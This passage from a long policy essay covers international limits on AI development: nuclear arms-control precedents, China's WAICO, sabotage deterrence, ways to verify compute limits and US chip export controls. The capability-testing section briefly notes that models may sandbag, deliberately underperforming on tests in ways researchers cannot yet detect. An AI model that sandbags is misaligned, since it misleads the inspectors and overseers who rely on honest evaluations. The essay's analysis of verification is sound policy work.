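| Military use is hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states agreed on limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". It contains five of the 24 technologies they studied, and the only arms control agreement on any of them is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. One problem was that a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

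These two features put AI as a whole in the dead zone. The same model can write business software or attack a foreign network, and its operator switches between these uses by changing the instructions. This conclusion is less certain than it may seem, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity, and much military AI falls into that category.

Limits on training the largest models are more promising than limits on AI in general. Few companies can afford such training, and they do it in a small number of very large data centres. The production of nuclear fuel is similarly concentrated, and states let inspectors see it because an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because the data centres also serve ordinary customers and perhaps the armed forces. A treaty that limited all very large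 training runs would not have to separate military from civilian ones, but it would give up some civilian benefits.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a UN commission with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

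The Soviet Union instead wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls were introduced, and it insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

Foreign inspectors would have toured the Soviet Union, a closed country, while its main rival, the United States, had the only atomic bombs and could have used their reports to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman note that a 1959 Soviet proposal to the UN described this general problem as a "contradiction" between the need for inspections and the danger that they would reveal too much before disarmament was complete.

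Gentler inspections would probably not have saved the plan, though. Stalin was already building a bomb, which his scientists tested in 1949. Under the plan he would have had to stop at once, while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being and would always know how to make them. The Soviet Union, which was behind, would have had to trust the United States to give up its advantage later.

### The 1972 limits on missiles and missile defence

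In 1964, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles and bombers at existing numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the freeze would also have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. Eight years later, the two governments signed one agreement limiting missile defences to two sites per country and another freezing the number of missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement provided for inspectors, so each side used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's.

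Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the 1972 limits on US and Soviet missile launchers possible. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in the Soviet missile force. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for its missiles, but by the end of the decade it was putting its military missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes helped, as did the Soviet build-up. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind.

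The two sides did not need the same motives to agree. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated the missile-defence treaty. The Soviet Union limited its missile launchers, which were as critical as any weapon it had, once the terms suited it. This history weakens a common argument against arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy, a sceptical American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states would limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals" (NIPP, 2026).

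NIPP would have a better case if it pointed out that the deal's launcher freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and that both countries went on to add thousands. AI developers could respond similarly to a limit on chips by putting more effort into better training methods. The freeze was temporary by design, and the missile-defence treaty lasted 30 years.

### New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. This eased the trade-off much as the factory sensor of 1987 had. The two countries also had similar arsenals and more than 20 years of practice with inspections.

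American and Russian inspectors carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let the Americans resume inspections, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. Vladimir Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them.

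Putin had obvious reasons to exaggerate, but his complaint fits the theory well. The inspections had not become more intrusive since 2011, but Russia now feared, or claimed to fear, that its opponents would use the results in a war. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on more than technology, and an AI treaty that was safe enough in a calm year might not survive a crisis over Taiwan.

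The treaty permitted only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did too, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The State Department had declared in January 2023 that Russia was breaking the treaty, although NIPP claims that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations for fear of losing an agreement.

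Trump has said he wants China in any new nuclear deal. Beijing refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

### What China says, and what it would gain

China publicly supports international AI governance while strongly defending its right to develop the technology. Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions. At the July 2026 launch of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He promised to balance development and security, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes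 AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

WAICO is not a UN body, although China supports a central role for the UN. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, so he, at least, does not seem to regard it as a rival to the UN.

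WAICO is close to starting work. In November 2026, China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement when its legislature voted for it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Russia's government has accepted it by decree, Клерк.ру reports, which would leave the agreement one short of the three ratifications it needs. The site also gives 26 November as the date for the agreement, but possibly only because the decree takes effect that day.

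WAICO members have held a first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian official asked for affordable access to chips and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. No G7 or EU country has joined, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

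China does not offer to slow AI down in any of these statements. In 2017 its government set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. At the conference that followed the WAICO signing, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times interpreted as a rebuke of American policy. China has not ruled out every limit, but it did not join September's call for binding safety measures and has shown no interest in a general slowdown.

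All of this suits a country in second place. Agreeing to freeze AI at today's level would keep China behind, as the 1964 freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. A UN process demands little of China while the United States refuses to take part, and it lets China complain to an audience about export controls. WAICO may also win foreign customers for Chinese technology. Beijing could have all these reasons to promote international governance and still sincerely believe in it.

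Self-interest does not explain everything, however. A compute cap set above China's present level but below America's should appeal to China, because it would let China catch up while holding America back, yet China has not proposed one. Its leaders may doubt that Washington would ever agree, may not believe that superintelligence is near, or may fear inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect closed societies to find arms control harder, because outsiders can learn less about them without inspectors, and inspectors reveal more. An offer from Beijing to let foreigners count the chips in some of its data centres would be better evidence of its intentions than another speech in favour of the UN.

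### Could threats of sabotage replace an agreement?

Rivals that find inspections hard to accept might still restrain each other without them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they already do. A state that saw a rival about to gain decisive power through AI would act to prevent it. It could steal information, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. Because each side knows this, both should be deterred from seeking dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

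The threat of sabotage might persuade a leader that prefers racing to sign a treaty, since its rival could wreck its most expensive projects. In the earlier example, the leader valued mutual racing at 3.2 and a treaty at 3, so sabotage that lowered the value of racing by more than 0.2 would make it prefer the treaty. The paper also recommends steps to make the threats less dangerous, such as building data centres away from cities and agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

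Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not a better training method. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers keep copies of their models and can move to other sites. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before.

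It is also doubtful whether a state would carry out the threat against a nuclear power. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it must strike first on uncertain evidence. It would strike only if p × D exceeded W, where p is the probability that the rival's project will succeed, D is the loss from being dominated and W is the expected loss from the war that might follow. If W is half of D, p must be above 50 per cent, and by the time a government is that sure, it may be too late to stop the project. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have struck back with nuclear weapons.

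Hendrycks has replied that deterrence does not have to be perfect, since a government that only suspects it will be sabotaged may still hold back. This argument is reasonable for covert cyberattacks, which are cheap and deniable. Some sabotage may also happen whether or not anyone calls it a strategy.

But MAIM requires each side to know how far the other has progressed, which brings back the problem that inspections were supposed to solve. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, scatter its chips and suspect every inspector of gathering information for an attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the threat of sabotage raises E(τ), so it could make an agreement harder to reach without being reliable enough to replace one.

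## Could compliance be verified?

To check that another country is keeping to a limit on AI, a government would need to know how many AI chips the country has, where they are, what they compute and what the resulting models can do. Chips and data centres are physical objects, so officials can count and photograph them. It is much harder to find out what the chips compute, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one running models for customers. Even an inspector with full access to a model may not discover everything it can do.

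A country could cheat by lying about its declared data centres or by hiding others, and a method that exposes the lies may not help find the hidden sites. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, two kinds of device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but engineers have not yet built or seriously tested much of the technology.

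### Chip production and sales records

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that monitors follow each chip from the factory to its final owner and enter its serial number in an international directory. If a chip disappeared on the way, its last holder would be responsible for it.

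Such records would show how many chips exist and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. A tenth of those, if they were as fast as H100s and all in one place, could match Grok 4's training compute in 145 days. Most of the missing chips probably belong to many small owners, so the danger is smaller than the total suggests.

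A directory of owners would not show who uses the chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes in a 2026 report that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Cloud companies would therefore have to keep records of their customers too. The directory would also be incomplete from the start, since companies have already sold millions of chips and smugglers have moved some of them.

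No international directory of chips exists yet, though chipmakers' sales records and American export controls supply parts of one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could reliably track new chips and, in the worst case, halt production. That seems technically right, but their analysis leaves out politics, and the plan needs the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China, which makes its own AI chips.

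### Satellites and power monitoring

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a large power supply and conspicuous cooling equipment. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. A reasonable figure including cooling and other overheads is 1.4 kW per chip, though Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW. At 1.4 kW per chip, 100,000 H100s draw 140 MW, while 1,000 draw 1.4 MW, like an ordinary commercial building. The table also shows how long each site would take to reach the MIRI draft's cap on new models.

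| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 kW | 10 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | Rows of cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | A very large industrial site |

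Cooling towers are the best clue that a building houses a data centre. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that size stands out. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small. It also used public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

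Electricity records could also help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW in the United States. A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records, whereas it can collect satellite images without permission.

Deliberate concealment makes verification less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule it out. Training spread across several small sites could also escape notice. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) cautiously assume that such training will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors will have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

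Existing satellites can monitor some limits much better than others. A site with 10,000 H100s, which is near the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is a quarter of Grok 4's training compute but 130 times the MIRI cap. If nobody combined sites, outsiders could therefore find most of the sites capable of breaking a very high cap, but they could miss smaller sites capable of breaking a low one. They could also monitor a limit on building very large data centres, much as each superpower counted the other's missile silos, but they could not tell whether an existing data centre was training a model or running one.

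### On-site inspection

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can match chips to a register, look for tampering and confirm that chips are switched off, but they cannot tell what a chip computed earlier unless it saved a record. Shavit proposes that every chip save occasional records of its work, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them.

If a share φ of the chips holds evidence of a violation, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all lack it is roughly (1 − φ)ˢ. To catch the violation with probability p, inspectors must check at least

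s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − φ)

Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s uses 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run. If the chips work at full speed, as Shavit assumes, the run reaches about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About 95 per cent of the chips will have saved a record in any given month, so φ is 3.8 per cent, and 60 inspections over the year give a 90 per cent chance of catching the owner. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 32 chips for a year, so the same formula gives roughly 7,600 inspections. The guarantee holds only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a record saved before a run passes the limit does not show a violation.

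Shavit also estimated that finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 chips per inspector each year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of inspectors needed, to fewer than 500. Staffing is therefore a much smaller problem than persuading governments to admit inspectors who might reveal what they learn to a rival. Taking the sampled chips to a neutral site would make governments easier to persuade.

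The 2026 survey of existing regimes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the IAEA's tools as accounting for nuclear material, inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental sampling. Most have a rough equivalent for chips, but sampling does not, which is an important limit on the nuclear comparison. Enriching uranium can leave particles that a cotton swab picks up years later, whereas a computation leaves no residue.

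No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors the right to enter AI data centres. If one did, inspectors could count chips and verify a shutdown with today's skills, but they could not reliably verify a subtler rule, such as a ban on one kind of training. IFP fears that an agreement to slow AI development could therefore become an agreement to stop it.

### Security features built into chips

Some features that inspectors could use to check compliance are already on sale. A leading AI chip can prove to an outsider that it is genuine and has current security updates. Another feature, confidential computing, seals off code and data from the machine's owner while letting an outsider check which code is running, as a speaker explained in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Cloud companies mainly use these features to reassure customers.

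Response times could also help to verify a chip's location. A server at a known location sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This would reveal a chip on the wrong continent, but it could not show which building the chip is in or what it is computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill that IFP wants Congress to pass, would require location checks to prevent smuggling.

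Shavit proposes that, at random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. It would also compute a hash, a short code that would no longer match the copy if anyone altered it. The owner would keep the copy and inspectors would collect the hash, which by itself reveals almost nothing about the model.

All these features require the inspecting country to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a hidden feature could go undetected in any inspection that leaves the chip usable. Suspicion is already high enough that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. An owner with unlimited access to a chip may also be able to defeat its protections, so Shavit wants inspectors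 to look for physical damage. Even if both countries accepted a new feature, chips with it would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply.

### Did the declared computation really run?

A saved piece of a model is useful only if inspectors can find out how the developer produced it. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which includes the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. The training described in the transcript must produce the pieces that the chips saved, so the developer cannot present the record of a different, harmless model.

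Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would pick a few stretches at random. For each, they would start from a saved copy, W_i, repeat the next k training steps and compare their result, W′_{i+k}, with the developer's copy, W_{i+k}. They would accept the stretch if the difference was below a small tolerance ε, since identical steps on real hardware give slightly different results. If 50 of 1,000 stretches were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time. Checking that sample would take 6 per cent of the computing used in the original run.

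That calculation assumes that a rerun exposes every false stretch it covers, which nobody has shown. Other computer scientists designed an earlier version of the test to settle disputes over who trained a model, and researchers have already fooled it. Shavit's version has to withstand a more dangerous opponent, a government that knows the true transcript and might spend more than the cost of the training run to forge another. Shavit left this problem open. The scheme also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so it would have to exempt some chips.

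Newer designs do not rely on the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every data cable that enters or leaves a group of machines. The tap records only hashes of the data. An auditor can later demand the data behind a particular hash, and the developer must send it to a sealed facility for checking. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), each country then repeats the sampled work on computers it trusts, and the two countries compare results.

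Taps are a sensible way to handle mutual suspicion because they are far simpler than AI chips, so the two countries could build them together in older factories and inspect them closely. But taps only cover the cables they are installed on, and Cankaya and colleagues' method does not cover undeclared chips.

Power sensors could provide a separate check. If a developer declared that half its chips were idle, the chips' power use should match that declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports measurements from an Nvidia H200, and its sources (2026) include recordings of training hidden among declared work for users. This laboratory work is a useful start, but a large data centre has thousands of chips doing different jobs at once.

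Small-scale prototypes of these tools now exist. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated computation on one rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including the tools' failures. Both companies stand to gain from optimism about verification, so the published failures will be better evidence than the companies' forecasts.

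### What can the finished model do?

Once inspectors know which model a developer trained, they can test it for dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. There, a developer could submit its model and an inspector could submit secret test questions, and each side would see only the result.

A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails may need better instructions or further training, or it may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging and cannot yet reliably detect. A rule that forbids a particular ability is therefore harder to check than a limit on training compute, even with perfect access. Anyone who obtained a copy of a finished model could also run it on hardware the agreement does not cover, so a laboratory test that found no violation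 would be weak evidence of how the model was later used.

### Interviews and protection for whistleblowers

A large AI project needs engineers, managers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report a violation. A treaty could give them a confidential way to do so, protect them from punishment and let inspectors interview them. These methods can reveal secret sites as well as false declarations, and governments could introduce them quickly because no new technology is needed.

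Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. If fear of the authorities cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance with 200 people also falls to 18 per cent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a loyal team may stay silent for years.

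The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long it can take to detect a violation. Thousands of people worked on it, but Western governments learned its scale only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, some 15 years after Moscow began secretly expanding it. Violations of an AI treaty might need to be detected sooner. Interviews could help if inspectors compared different people's accounts, although skilled liars could still agree on a story. Better lie detectors might also help, but a government could use them against dissidents.

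### How long would the missing tools take, and what would they cost?

Harack and colleagues compared what states could verify in 2025 with what they might verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
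| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They thought devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. About a year later, IFP found that no verification technology was mature and that barely 50 people worked on the technical side. Nobody has made the effort that the estimate assumes, so IFP's finding does not refute it. Interest is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May 2026 on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A few years still seems a safer assumption than several months, because the devices must survive attacks by governments as well as work in a demonstration.

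The development costs look modest for a major government. IFP says that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also quotes RAND's estimates that a secure data centre for running finished models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a large version. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for a single site with 100,000 H100s would cost about nine times the highest of these estimates. But these figures exclude the costs of fitting devices to existing data centres, paying inspectors and slowing customers' work.

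### Would national intelligence suffice in the meantime?

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among the verification layers that might be enough on their own, and say a country may be able to use it without anyone's consent. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical. They think spying can help uncover undeclared sites but is unlikely to give reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments made a deal before the new verification tools were ready.

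The sceptics have the better case when the limit is on training. An agency may break into a rival's network and learn a great deal, then lose access the next day when the rival fixes the flaw it used. If the agency finds a violation, it may be unable to prove it to other countries without exposing its source, and many would hesitate to take its word after the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The rival may also mistake the intrusion for preparation for sabotage.

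Intelligence gathering is much better suited to verifying a limit on large buildings. Both countries could use today's satellites, informants and sales records to check, though not perfectly, a temporary freeze on new data centres above 100 MW, enough for about 70,000 H100s. But they could still train larger models in the data centres they already have.

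## What does the United States do alone and with chosen partners?

The United States already tries to control where the world's AI chips go, but its aim is to keep the best ones from China, not to check a limit that both countries accept. It mainly uses export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods abroad without a government licence. It imposes these controls unilaterally. China never agreed to them, nor did Malaysia or Brazil, whose companies must also obey them.

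### How American law reaches foreign chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. American goods stay under these rules after they leave the country, so a Thai company may need US government permission to resell an Nvidia server to a neighbouring country. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American software or machinery, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

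The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A year later it extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

Biden went much further a week before he left office in January 2025. His "diffusion rule" required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and quotas for some buyers elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It also controlled exports of the trained parameters of advanced models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but days earlier Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule, and they formally repealed it in November 2026. Neither president asked for other countries' consent, though Trump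 has preferred to bargain with governments one at a time rather than ration chips by country as Biden wanted to.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent fee going to the US government. The H200 is faster than anything Nvidia could previously sell in China but is not its best chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the new rule, sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

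Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese dependence on American chips is useful to Washington, whereas the 2022 controls were based on the view that Chinese access to the chips is a danger. Some level of sales may keep Chinese buyers dependent without helping them catch up, but the US government has a reason to allow too many because it collects a quarter of the price.

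### The rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips can often rent time on them at a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the data centre sends the customer no hardware or software. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that largely reverses this position.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 or H200 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the licence threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. In a year,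 that many chips could perform about 10²⁵ useful operations, which is the European Union's threshold for systemic risk but a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

The rule counts linked data centres that share work as one, so a company should not be able to avoid it by splitting a large training run across several sites. It also covers customers that pass the computing power on to others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre will not provide information about its customers. Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as ones that suggest products or videos.

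Suppliers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high there. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover rental, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer.

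WilmerHale also doubts that the 2018 act authorises all of this. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now claims much of that power anyway by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a new transfer of the chips. A company might persuade a court that BIS has exceeded its authority, though the 2018 act exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

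Malaysia shows how a country can come to enforce a rule it did not help make. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The second finance minister nevertheless said "We will comply". Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

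Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the controlled chips they import. Inspectors would want the same records under a treaty, so export controls may be helping to prepare for verification. The records will be incomplete at first. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that companies that rent out only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

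China's commerce ministry immediately said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is easier to defend than the charge of coercion, since the rule regulates dealings between Chinese and Malaysian companies in Malaysia.

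### Have the controls kept chips from China?

The official figures on H200 sales are better evidence of Washington's policy than of China's supply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that these approvals, from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

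If all the approved chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could match Grok 4's training compute in a little over two weeks. But few seem to have arrived. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) describes records in which the approved orders are marked "not shipped". Chinese restrictions were also an obstacle. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had been told not to let the H200 in, probably because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The approvals show how far Washington was prepared to relax its controls, and the requests show strong demand, but neither shows how much computing power China gained.

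Smuggling cases are better evidence about enforcement. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer. On 24 November, Washington blacklisted the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than two years, and nobody has proved the allegations in court. Such cases show that people try to evade the controls, but not how often they succeed, because undetected smuggling never leads to a case. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This estimate supports the claim that smuggling matters, but its range is too wide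 to support much more.

Keeping chips out of China clearly did not keep Chinese developers from using them before November 2026. Because the diffusion rule was not enforced, companies in Singapore and elsewhere could buy chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, as Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* describes. Moonshot AI's alleged use of Nvidia chips in Thailand is one example. It is too early to say whether the new rule will end the practice or move it to countries that inspect less.

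How long the controls can work depends partly on China's own production. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Outside estimates were higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC-made components. On Kessler's figure, the sales that BIS approved in six months were more than four times Huawei's output for a year, so the controls were withholding chips that China could not yet replace. Nvidia has long argued that the controls also help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. The controls can both cause a shortage now and strengthen China's industry later.

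### Have they kept Chinese models behind?

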